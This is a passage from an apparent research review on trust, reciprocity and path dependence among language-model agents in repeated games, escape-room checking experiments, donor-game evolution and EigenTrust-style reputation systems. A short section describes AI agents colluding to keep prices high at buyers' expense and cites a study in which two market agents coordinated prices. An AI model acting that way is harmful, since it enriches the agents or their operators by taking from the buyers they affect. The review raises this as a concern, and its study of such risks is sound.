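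*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026), a companion report on reciprocity, combines the trust model with agents that respond to each other's recent behaviour. Its simulations met the report's test for forgiveness in 87.9% of 15,625 parameter settings, which again suggests that damaged trust usually recovers.

### Agents trained on the model

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) turns this work into 20 simulated environments for reinforcement learning, five of which concern trust and reputation. In one of these five, RecoveryRace, two agents have 150 steps to rebuild trust after a crisis. The trust rule in the documentation keeps the rates of 0.10 and 0.30 but omits dependence and damage. Under that rule, repairing the violation in the example would take 9 cooperative acts instead of 16.

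Pant and Yu trained agents with 16 learning algorithms. Some agents learned independently, from their own experience. Others had access to information about all the agents during training but acted separately afterwards. In the trust environments, the independent learners consistently earned at least as much as the others. Pant and Yu suggest that centralised training disrupts the patterns of give and take that independent learners discover gradually. They compared the agents' rewards, which does not show whether pairs that began with low trust ended up cooperating less.

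They also tested whether an agent could build up trust and then exploit it. In 504 tests across the environments, an agent that switched abruptly from cooperation to defection never gained at its partners' expense. An agent that gradually cooperated less over the last fifth of an episode did gain in 6 of the 20 environments, but by no more than 0.41%. The agents in these tests followed fixed scripts, so the results describe the environments' payoffs, not how trained agents behave.

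### How language models respond to a failure

Chen provides direct evidence on language-model agents from the escape-room game, in which agents pay to check one another's parts of a password. Three of the four agents, A, B and C, run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines whether its answer is right or wrong in each game. Each part of the password is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and an agent can pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it itself. If the team escapes, each surviving agent scores the coins it has left. An agent that dies scores nothing.

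The agents never learn directly that D was wrong. They can see which agents endorse the same answer to a puzzle, but not the answer itself. If an agent checks D's puzzle and gets a different result, the others see that there are now two different answers. If an agent submits a wrong password and dies, the survivors know that some part of it was wrong, but not which part.

Chen compared the memoryless baseline with runs in which the agents carried a summary from game to game. In those runs, D was either always right or failed on a fixed schedule. There were 5 runs per model in which D was always right, 10 runs for each failure schedule, and at least 50 memoryless games. The next table shows the average number of checks the three agents made per game in total, and the share of those checks aimed at D. It covers only games in which D was right, so the figures for a first-game failure come from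 the ten games after it.

| Model | Checks: no memory | Checks: clean record | Checks: D failed in game 1 | Share on D: no memory | Share on D: clean record | Share on D: D failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 14% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 0% | 28% |
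| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 24% | 22% |

The first four models came to trust D, cutting their checks by about 60% to 85% when it had a clean record. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checks by 41%, and Gemini Flash by only 8%, which could be chance. The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this. One Opus agent, for example, cited a perfectly reliable pattern in earlier games as its reason to stop checking.

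A failure in the first game increased checking by very different amounts across the models. GPT-5.1 made almost three times as many checks as with a clean record, but still fewer than half as many as with no memory. Gemini Pro made more than four times as many as with a clean record, returning to about its level with no memory, even though D was right in all ten games that followed. Opus still reduced its checks by 78% as much as it did for a partner with a clean record.

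Chen writes that checking after a first-game failure settles well above the clean-record level but below the memoryless baseline. This is true of Opus and GPT-5.1, but Gemini Pro and GPT-5.4 mini ended up above their baselines, and Gemini Flash checked less after a failure than with a clean record. Sonnet averaged almost the same number of checks in the two conditions (2.19 and 2.20) and aimed nearly the same share at D.

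The comparison with a clean record is also less exact than it looks in the table. The clean-record runs continued until behaviour settled, while the runs with failures stopped after 11 games. Longer runs include more late games in which the agents hardly check, which lowers the average number of checks. Chen's significance tests for the number of checks compare each condition with the memoryless baseline, not with the clean record.

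### Suspicion of one partner or of everyone

An agent that has seen a failure can check the partner responsible more often or become more careful with everyone. Chen finds that GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro focus on the partner that failed, since the share of their checks aimed at it rose far above the baseline for agents without memory. Opus and Sonnet showed no such rise, and Chen concludes that they re-check the whole team. If agents respond this way, one unreliable partner can lead them to spend more effort checking reliable ones.

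The number of checks on each agent makes the contrast less clear. After the failure, Gemini Pro made about 0.8 checks per game on D, compared with none when D had a clean record. It also made more checks on the other agents, about 2.0 instead of 0.6, although they had done nothing wrong. Opus made about 0.5 checks on D instead of 0.2, and 1.6 on the others instead of 1.2. Gemini Pro's checks on reliable teammates therefore increased more than Opus's did, although Chen classes Gemini Pro as a model that targets the culprit.

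The baseline share also depends on the models' checking habits. In the first round of a memoryless game, every model checks only the first two puzzles, and D always has the fourth. Models that check little therefore rarely reach D's puzzle unless they have a reason to. This leaves more room for an increase in GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro than in Opus and Sonnet, whose baseline shares were already close to an even split.

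### Failures close together

For Opus and Sonnet, Chen also gives the results for every failure schedule.

| Games in which D failed | Opus: checks | Opus: share on D | Sonnet: checks | Sonnet: share on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
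| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

When the two failures came in the first two games, Opus and Sonnet each directed more than half of their later checks at D. When the failures came in games 1 and 5, the share was 37% for Opus and 24% for Sonnet. Clustering the failures therefore changed whom the agents checked but barely changed the total number of checks.

Chen describes this as a general difference between clustered and spread failures, and writes in the caption to these results that both clustered schedules kept targeting well above the spread one. This is true of Sonnet, but Opus aimed 27% of its checks at D under the mid-run schedule (failures in games 4 and 5), compared with 37% under the spread schedule (failures in games 1 and 5). One likely reason is that the mid-run average includes games 1 to 3, when D had not yet failed and agents had no reason to single it out, whereas the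 spread average includes only games after a failure. The pooled figures therefore don't show whether the mid-run cluster had a weaker effect on Opus.

The contrast between clustered failures (games 1 and 2) and spread failures (games 1 and 5) doesn't have this problem, and ordinary updating rules fail to predict it. The Beta rule gives the same final estimate for both, because it only counts successes and failures. Exponential smoothing gives a lower estimate after the spread failures, because the second one is more recent. The equations of Pant and Yu also give a slightly lower estimate after the spread failures. With one-unit violations, a dependence of 0.5 and initial trust of 0.8, trust after game 11 is 0.55 for the clustered failures and 0.53 for the spread ones.

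Chen attributes this to the agents keeping their history as a short narrative. An agent can more easily write that D is unreliable after two adjacent failures than after two isolated ones, which form a less clear pattern. The explanation is plausible for agents that rely on a written summary, but Chen did not vary the summaries to test it.

The agents may also be more likely to detect a second failure when it comes right after the first. If a conflict over D's answer in game 1 leads them to check D in game 2, they find the second error and know that D made it. By game 5 they may have stopped checking D, and a wrong answer can then kill an agent without revealing which part of the password was wrong. The agents would then have different evidence after the two schedules, even though D failed equally often in both.

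### What the failures did to the scores

Scores in this game measure coordination quality because they count the costs of both checking and deaths. The maximum score is 4 coins per agent per game. The table shows each model's score when D never failed and how much that score changed when D failed in the games listed.

| Model | Score with no failure | Change: game 1 | Change: games 1–2 | Change: games 1–3 | Change: games 4–5 | Change: games 1 and 5 |
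|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | −0.54 | −0.93 | −1.20 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | −1.26 | −1.87 | −1.78 | −1.22 | −1.93 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.44 | −0.90 | −1.06 | −1.35 | −1.09 | −1.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | −0.41 | −0.71 | −1.04 | −0.92 | −0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | −0.22 | −0.37 | −0.53 | −0.68 | −0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | +0.31 | −0.17 | +0.07 | −0.11 | +0.17 |

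With a reliable partner, Gemini Pro scored almost as well as GPT-5.1, but a single failure in the first game lowered its average by 1.26 coins. The failed game can account for at most about 0.35 of this, since it is one game in 11. The rest must come from the ten games in which D was right. Gemini Pro's suspicion after the failure did more harm than the failed game, because its additional checks cost each agent about 0.7 coins per game, which explains most of the remaining loss.

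Sonnet lost only 0.22 coins on average, which the first game alone could explain. It scored less than Gemini Pro with a reliable partner but more in four of the five failure schedules. Chen concludes that the best trust policy depends on how often partners are likely to fail.

Small differences between these scores mean little. Gemini Flash scored higher when D failed in the first game than when D never failed, probably by chance. The ranking also depends on the game's penalty for waiting, which caused most deaths for every model (68% for GPT-5.1).

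### Whether an early failure matters more than a later one

Chen reports that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. A partner with a clean record gains the agents' trust within a few games, but one that fails at the start gains it only gradually. This resembles asymmetric updating, in which failures count for more than successes, but a rule that weights both equally would also produce it. Under the Beta rule with a neutral start, three successes bring the estimate to 0.8. If the partner fails its first task, reaching 0.8 takes seven successes.

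Chen tested whether the timing of failures matters by comparing the share of checks aimed at D in games 9 to 11. After failures in games 1 and 2, the share was 55% for Opus, 82% for GPT-5.1 and 21% for Gemini Pro. After failures in games 4 and 5, it was 39%, 92% and 43%. Chen interprets Opus's lower figure after the later failures as a first-impression effect: three good games at the start protect D's reputation later. For the other two models, failures after a good record seemed to leave more suspicion.

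But the agents had less time to recover from the later failures. Games 9 to 11 come seven to nine games after a failure in game 2, but only four to six games after one in game 5. If suspicion fades with time, it should be higher after the later failures, as it was for GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro. Fading can't explain the result for Opus, which was less suspicious of D after the later failures even though they were more recent. That makes Opus the better evidence that early events have extra influence, but the result is based on the last three games of ten runs per schedule. A fairer test would compare the models the same number of games after the last failure.

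Runs of 11 games are too short to show whether an early failure has a permanent effect. D also followed a fixed script, so the agents' distrust could not make it behave worse, as distrust can when two agents adapt to each other.

In the game, an agent that distrusts D also checks D's answer and finds that it is right, which gives the agent evidence for trusting D again. A planner that works alone doesn't get this evidence. An early failure would be more likely to cause permanent distrust if the agents could escape without using D's answer.

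## Whether groups of language-model agents depend on how they start

An experimenter can test for path dependence by randomising only the opening. Suppose 80 pairs of agents, all running on the same model, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 500 rounds. The experimenter writes the first five rounds into their records, showing mutual cooperation to 40 randomly chosen pairs and mutual defection to the other 40. From round six, the agents choose for themselves, with the same instructions, payoffs and memory in every pair. If the opening has a permanent effect, the two groups will still cooperate at different rates in the last 100 rounds, and the difference will persist in longer runs.

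A limited memory makes the result easier to interpret. By round 26, an agent that sees only the last 20 rounds can no longer see the scripted moves. If the two sets of pairs still differ long after that, the agents' own later moves must be sustaining the difference, which is lock-in.

The experimenter has to choose the openings because those that agents choose themselves can predict later behaviour for several reasons.

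| What drives the agents | Do their own openings predict later play? | Gap just after a scripted opening | Gap after a long time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed disposition | Yes | None | None |
| A slowly fading memory of the start | For a while | Large | None |
| Path dependence | Yes | Large | Large |

Each pair counts as one observation because its two agents influence each other. With 40 pairs in each set, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 80% of one set and 50% of the other ended up cooperating. Chen's escape-room experiment resembles this test because a script decided when one teammate failed, but its runs with failures stopped after eleven games.

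### Generations of agents in the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, found early signs that how a group starts might determine how it develops. Their agents played the donor game, in which one agent gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs, alternating between giving and receiving. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. But each donor sees what share its recipient gave last time, what share that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds back, so an agent has reason to donate partly in the hope that later donors will reward generosity.

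After the 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own versions, and join the survivors for the next generation. Each run lasts ten generations and uses a single model.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times per model. On average, resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, though several of its runs improved and then crashed. With GPT-4o, they fell slightly in all five runs. These differences between models are not path dependence, because the model has to be held constant.

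Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude, in which the first generation had given away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average. It failed in the other two, where the first generation had given 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may end in mutual defection if early cooperation is below some threshold.

Five runs are too few to establish this. Even if early giving had no effect on the outcome, the two runs that failed would be the two that started least generously one time in ten. The first-generation figure is also an average over 12 rounds, so it includes the agents' reactions to one another as well as their opening moves. Every later generation brought six newly written strategies, so a run could also have failed by chance, for example because of the strategies written in generation four. One could test the threshold by giving the first generation strategies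 that donate 40% in some runs and 60% in others, while keeping everything else the same.

The final resources also exaggerate the differences in behaviour between runs, because donations compound. If every agent always gave 45%, they would end a generation with an average of about 260 units each, compared with about 510 if they always gave 53%.

Claude's growing generosity may not require selection. If each new agent writes a strategy that gives six points more than the survivors' strategies do, average giving rises by three points per generation, even if survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility, noting that new agents were often more generous than the survivors with Claude and less generous with GPT-4o. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that the donor-game design can't rule this out, and they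 included the missing control in their own experiment.

Their agents, 20 at a time, answered arithmetic questions for money. When one went bankrupt, a new agent took its place with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the control, the researchers removed agents at random and copied random survivors, but accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise could be due to chance (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), and the control replaced more agents per round than the market did. Still, rewriting alone may have caused a sizeable part of the improvement. A donor game with random survival would show whether rewriting alone also accounts for a sizeable part of any increase in Claude's generosity.

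Biased rewriting could explain why Claude's groups tended to improve and GPT-4o's to decline, but not why two of Claude's five groups failed, because the same bias applied to all five. It could explain those failures only if the bias depended on how each group started, for example if Claude made generous advice more generous and stingy advice stingier.

In the market experiment, chance helped decide whose descendants survived but had much less influence on how they behaved. A second market charged agents for the length of their answers, and in eight of its ten runs the entire final population descended from a single founder. The founders were different in every run, but average accuracy fell to 10%, and no population ended up more accurate than any population from the first market.

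### How much of the past agents can see

An agent's memory determines how long it can see an early failure. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past rounds visible to agents from 0 to 80. They tested seven open models in four games, with copies of one model playing each other for 500 rounds, and ran each combination three times. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a version of the trust game, the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In the public goods game, three agents can each contribute to a shared pot or keep their money and still benefit from what the others put in. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a price, and the one who names the lower price earns more. The instructions asked agents to maximise their long-term reward and mentioned a 99% chance of another round.

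In many cases, cooperation was highest when agents could see between one and five rounds. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 36 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 83 | 93 | 99 | 58 | 7 |
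| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1 | 0 | 51 | 45 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 4 | 90 | 83 | 71 | 63 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 26 | 98 | 89 | 50 | 35 | 8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 combinations in which longer histories reduced cooperation and ten in which cooperation stayed at 95% or more. The size of the decline varied a lot. In the trust game, for instance, Mistral-7B's cooperation fell only from 38% to 35% when the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds.

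In their explanation of the decline, an agent eventually defects, perhaps by accident, and its partner retaliates. This exchange soon disappears if agents can see only two rounds, but if they can see 80, it stays in the record for 80 rounds and gives both agents a reason to defect again, which adds more defections to the record. As the history grew, the agents wrote less about cooperation and its future benefits, but their written reasoning did not become much more suspicious.

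Several further experiments support this account:

- In the trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the record matters and not only its length.
- When an agent that saw 80 rounds played one that saw two, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less. With Llama-4-Scout, the difference was 28 points.
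- With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it had to reason in writing first, and 100% of the time when it only stated its choice. This effect was common but not universal. GPT-OSS-120B earned less in the same setting without written reasoning.

They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, this training raised its cooperation from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, which it hadn't trained on. This is weaker evidence for their explanation, because 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate regardless of what had happened in earlier rounds.

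Giving agents invented histories is similar to the randomised-opening test, but the agents could see those histories throughout the game. An effect that lasts only while an agent is reading a false record is not path dependence. The experimenters could have shown the invented rounds once, at the start, and let real rounds gradually replace them.

The best evidence of path dependence is the difference between runs. With the last 40 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 34% of its choices in the traveller's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three runs. Those figures are only possible if one pair cooperated almost always and the other two almost never. Because they are averages over 500 rounds, the pairs must have diverged near the beginning and stayed apart long after the first moves had dropped out of view. This looks much more like the theory in which two agents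 settle into either full trust or full distrust. A fixed disposition can't explain the split, since all three pairs used the same model and instructions.

Other combinations also became less predictable as memory grew. In the public goods game, the standard deviation between Llama-4-Scout's runs was 0.2 points with two rounds visible and 24 points with 80. Liu and colleagues think a longer memory magnifies the effects of early accidents. At some history lengths, even the retrained Mistral-7B collapsed into undercutting in one or two of eight traveller's dilemma runs. But three or eight runs are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, and nobody controlled the first moves.

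In the prisoner's dilemma, five models cooperated in virtually every round whenever they could see at least one past round. Because these groups had almost no defections to react to, their records don't show how quickly, if at all, they would recover from a bad opening. Testing this would require a scripted defection.

### The order of past outcomes

The order in which agents experience the same events can also affect how well they coordinate. A team at Fudan University, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, studied 50 GPT-5 agents that each decided whether to join an activity at a given price. Agent i values the activity itself at θᵢ, a different whole number from 0 to 49 for each agent. If N agents join at price p, an agent that joins gains

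θᵢ + βN − p.

The *network effect* β is how much each participant adds to the value for the others, either 0.25 or 0.75. Before deciding, each agent predicts N. The researchers compared these predictions with the *fulfilled expectation equilibrium*, the level of participation that comes about if everyone expects it. Here it is roughly

N = (50 − p) / (1 − β).

With β = 0.25 and a price of 27.49, for example, 30 agents should join.

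In theory, history has no lasting effect in this game. If everyone expects ten more participants than the equilibrium number, only about 10β extra agents join, which is 2.5 or 7.5 depending on β. If everyone then expects that turnout again at the same price, the error shrinks by the same factor. Because agents come in whole numbers, a few neighbouring levels of participation can also sustain themselves. Unlike the stag hunt, though, the game has no second, distant equilibrium in which a pessimistic group could get stuck.

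Each group went through six prices, which rose, fell, swung towards a middle value or swung away from it. The groups faced the same set of equilibrium levels in different orders. Agents could see a short, medium or long record of earlier rounds. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between their predictions and the equilibrium number of participants.

| Order of prices | β = 0.25, shortest record | β = 0.25, longest record | β = 0.75, shortest record | β = 0.75, longest record |
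|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Swinging outwards | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |
| Swinging inwards | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |

With no record, the errors were 6.7 and 14.0, so a long record of steadily changing prices cut the error by more than half. But when prices swung inwards and the network effect was strong, agents did no better with even the longest record than with none. *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI* (Liu, Dou and Li, 2025) reports that in an experiment with a similar design, showing prices in random order prevented the agents' expectations from converging.

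Longer memory generally helped in the network game, but it often reduced cooperation in the social dilemmas. One likely reason is that agents in the network game have no defections to punish, so a longer record only gives them more data about how participation responds to price.

The researchers chose the order of prices, so these differences can't come from the agents' dispositions. But they measured the errors while the groups' histories were still different, and each run ended after the sixth price. The result is outcome dependence in Page's sense, where what happened earlier affects what happens next. To test for a lasting effect, researchers could hold the price constant for all groups after the sixth round and see whether the groups' predictions converged.

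### Openings that come from a fixed disposition

In several other experiments, agents' opening moves seem to reflect how their model usually plays. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the same four kinds of game and found that the newer ones nearly always defected in one-off games, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of them.

In one repeated version of the games, partners changed every round and each agent saw its new partner's recent history. No agent had a history in the first round, so bad experience can't explain defection then. Apart from the two Gemini models, agents failed to cooperate in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B often defected first in these games even when they would keep the same partner.

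If a group of agents starts with defection and ends badly, the start and the end may both result from the model's disposition. It is also possible that the disposition causes the first defection and the partners' reactions make it last. Tewolde and colleagues found some support for this: when partners changed, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But the agents also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which is hard to explain as trust built on experience. The repeated games lasted five rounds on average, too short to show where the groups would settle.

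In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied 10,000 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. They multiplied all the payoffs by a common factor ranging from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20's average cooperation still ranged from 27% to 91%. An agent's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's.

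This could mean that agents repeat what they did before, in which case a scripted opening might have a lasting effect. But the same pattern appears if agents have different fixed dispositions and their last move has no influence on their next one. Suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and half cooperate 10% of the time, regardless of what happened before. Among agents that have just cooperated, 90% are of the cooperative kind, so the chance of cooperation in the next round is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Among agents that have just defected, it is 18%.

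Han and colleagues told some agents in their games to be cooperative and others to be selfish. This one-line instruction changed Qwen3-235B's cooperation by 68 to 91 points, depending on the payoffs, but the agents told to be selfish cooperated more. An experimenter could separate habit from disposition by writing random first moves into the agents' records.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of persistence without adaptation. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and, in each of ten rounds, add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining money with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is more than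 20 when p is below one half.

The agents barely responded to this difference. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. Several models identified the more profitable strategy in separate questions but hardly changed what they paid. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the zero-risk contributions. Under those instructions, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk.

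Huynh and colleagues also placed each model among five scripted partners. If these partners never contribute, one agent can add at most 40 of the 120 units needed to reach the target, so it should contribute nothing. No model did this consistently, and two kept contributing after the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it.

Suppose an agent pays 2 in every round because its instructions suggest an equal split. Its first payment perfectly predicts its tenth. But it would still pay 2 in round four if a script had made it pay nothing for the first three rounds, or if its partners had been stingy in those rounds. Its behaviour lasts because the model and its instructions stay the same. This is not path dependence, because a different start would not have changed what the agent does later.

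The collective-risk experiment doesn't prove that real models are this rigid. An agent that fails to find the most profitable response to its partners might still react to a hostile opening in some other way. The scripted partners also behaved the same way throughout each game, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the opening.

### When lasting cooperation harms others

Lasting cooperation would not always be desirable, even if a good opening did produce it. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing different firms could cooperate to manipulate prices. They leave open how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tian in which two market agents coordinated their prices with guidance from another language model.

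Suppose two agents sell the same product, which costs 4 per unit to make, to 100 buyers who will each pay up to 10. If the agents distrust each other and compete, the price falls to 5, each sells 50 units, and each earns 50. If each trusts the other not to undercut it, each can charge 10 and earn 300. Their joint profit rises from 100 to 600, but the extra 500 comes from the buyers.

Judged only by the agents' joint result, keeping prices high together is a great improvement in coordination. Path dependence would make this worse for the buyers, because a few friendly rounds at the start could keep prices high for years. When agents gain at other people's expense, the joint result must include the effects on those people to show whether more trust is better.

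## How reputation and partner choice spread early trust

Even if only one planner sees a coder's first failure, others can hear about it. The planner might leave a public rating, write a note in shared memory, or answer another planner's question about the coder. Agents that have never worked with the coder then trust it less from the start, and some may never give it a first task. An early success spreads in the same way and can bring the coder work from planners that have never worked with it.

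A planner can learn as much from ten honest reports on ten different tasks as from ten tasks of its own, without the risk. But several reports may describe the same task.

### Copied reports

Suppose a coder that succeeds 90% of the time fails its first task, which planner A gave it. A records the failure in a shared memory, planners B, C and D read the record, and all four tell planner E that the coder failed. E starts from Beta(3, 2), so counting the failure once would lower its estimate of the coder's success rate to 0.50, and it could keep delegating, as in the earlier example. If E counts the four reports as separate failures, its estimate drops to 3/9 = 0.33. It then works alone and gets no results that could correct the mistake.

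The copies would do harm even if E had to keep delegating, because E would need nine successes in a row, instead of three, before it accepted the coder's work unchecked.

E can avoid this if every report names the task it describes, because E can then count each task once. Reports can also overlap partly. Two agents that check the same coder separately may run on the same model and misread its work in the same way. If the correlation between any two reports is ρ, then n reports carry about as much information as

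n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent reports, and four exact copies are worth one.

### EigenTrust and the peers trusted in advance

A reputation system also needs a way to decide whose reports count. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents a method for file-sharing networks, where members, called peers, download files directly from one another and some supply fakes. EigenTrust weights each peer's ratings by that peer's own reputation. It gives each peer a single score in four steps.

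1. **Local ratings.** Peer i counts its good downloads from peer j and subtracts the bad ones, which gives sᵢⱼ.
2. **Normalisation.** Peer i sets negative ratings to zero and divides each rating by the total, so cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0). Every peer therefore has one unit of trust to hand out and gains nothing by exaggerating. A peer that supplied fakes and a peer that i has never met both get zero.
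3. **Repeated averaging.** Each peer's new score is the trust it receives, weighted by the current scores of the peers that give it: new tⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ. Each repetition brings in opinions from one step further away.
4. **Peers trusted in advance.** The designer chooses some peers and gives them a fixed share a of all trust in every round: new tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + apⱼ. Here pⱼ is divided equally among the chosen peers and is zero for the rest.

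The last step protects the network from groups of malicious peers that praise only one another. If no outside peer trusts any of them, their scores fall to zero. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that the first few peers to join are often safe choices for the trusted set, because early users have little reason to wreck the network.

To see how much this choice matters, suppose peers A and B deal mostly with each other, and so do C and D. Each gives its usual partner a net rating of 8 and each of the other two a rating of 1, so it splits its trust 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Let a be 0.2, and let A be the only peer trusted in advance. If A starts with all the trust, then after the first round A has 0.2, B has 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and C and D have 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 each. Further rounds bring the scores to the values in the table.

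| Peer | Nobody trusted in advance | A trusted in advance | C trusted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The peers' ratings are the same in all three columns, but B's score is almost twice D's when the designer trusts A and about half of D's when the designer trusts C.

The starting scores have no lasting effect, because each round of averaging shrinks the gap between any two sets of starting scores by at least a fifth. The formula adds the trusted set again in every round, so its effect is permanent. A would keep a score of 0.2 even if all the other peers stopped giving it any trust.

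The trusted set is a lasting difference in conditions, so this is not path dependence by the definition used here. If the designer removed the set and the ratings had not changed, all four scores would return to 0.25. But peers may use the scores to choose partners. A and B would then get more downloads and ratings, and removing the trusted set would no longer make the four scores equal.

### How early choices attract more

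Kamvar and colleagues simulated this feedback with 20 honest peers and no trusted set. When every peer downloaded from the highest-scoring peer that answered its request, one peer kept gaining reputation and was on course to serve almost every request it could. A different peer led in each run. Early luck may explain which peer led, but the simulation also assigned files at random, so some peers may have had more to offer.

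Local ratings in EigenTrust favour peers that are already busy, because they count good downloads minus bad ones instead of measuring the success rate. A peer with 90 good downloads and 10 bad ones gets a rating of 80, while a newcomer with 5 good downloads and no bad ones gets 5.

The simplest model of this process is the Polya urn described earlier, with two coders as the colours and their ratings as the balls. If a coder has r of the N ratings, its expected share after the next task is

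(r + r/N) / (N + 1) = r/N.

On average, then, an uneven split does not move back towards one half. Each new rating also changes the shares less than the one before, so the early tasks matter most. If both coders start with one rating, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In that case, the coder that gets the first task ends up with most of the work in 75% of runs, and one that gets eight of the first ten tasks does so in 97%. Having more initial ratings weakens this effect. If both coders start with ten ratings instead of one, the standard deviation of the final share falls from 0.29 to 0.11.

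The urn adds a rating for every task, whether or not the coder succeeds, so it doesn't describe ratings that track quality. Suppose only successes add a rating, and the two coders succeed 90% and 60% of the time. The better coder's share then approaches 1 whoever got the first tasks, so the early advantage is temporary, though it can last a long time. By the time the better coder has 1,000 ratings, the other typically has about 100. With success rates of 90% and 80%, the weaker coder would still have roughly 460. If the coders are equally good, the urn's result still holds, but the planners lose little by favouring one of them.

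The urn model also assumes that planners choose coders in proportion to their number of ratings. If planners choose by average rating instead, a mediocre coder can't stay ahead just by doing more jobs, because its average approaches its true success rate. A coder with a bad early average may still get no chance to improve it, because planners avoid it. If planners favour the leader more than proportionally, for example by choosing in proportion to the square of the number of ratings, one coder eventually gets all the work. This can be the worse coder if it has a lucky start, even if only successes count.

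To spread the work, Kamvar and colleagues also tried choosing peers in proportion to their scores, with a 10% chance of picking a peer whose score was zero. The peer they highlight then handled 8% of downloads, when an equal share would have been 5%. In their simulations, this method kept out fakes as well as always choosing the top peer did.

Limited capacity and rising prices can break the cycle too. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 language-model agents that each booked freight daily for 30 days. They chose among 20 carriers, some with long records and some with no reviews. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to the same carrier. The agents had similar preferences from the start and had not copied one another.

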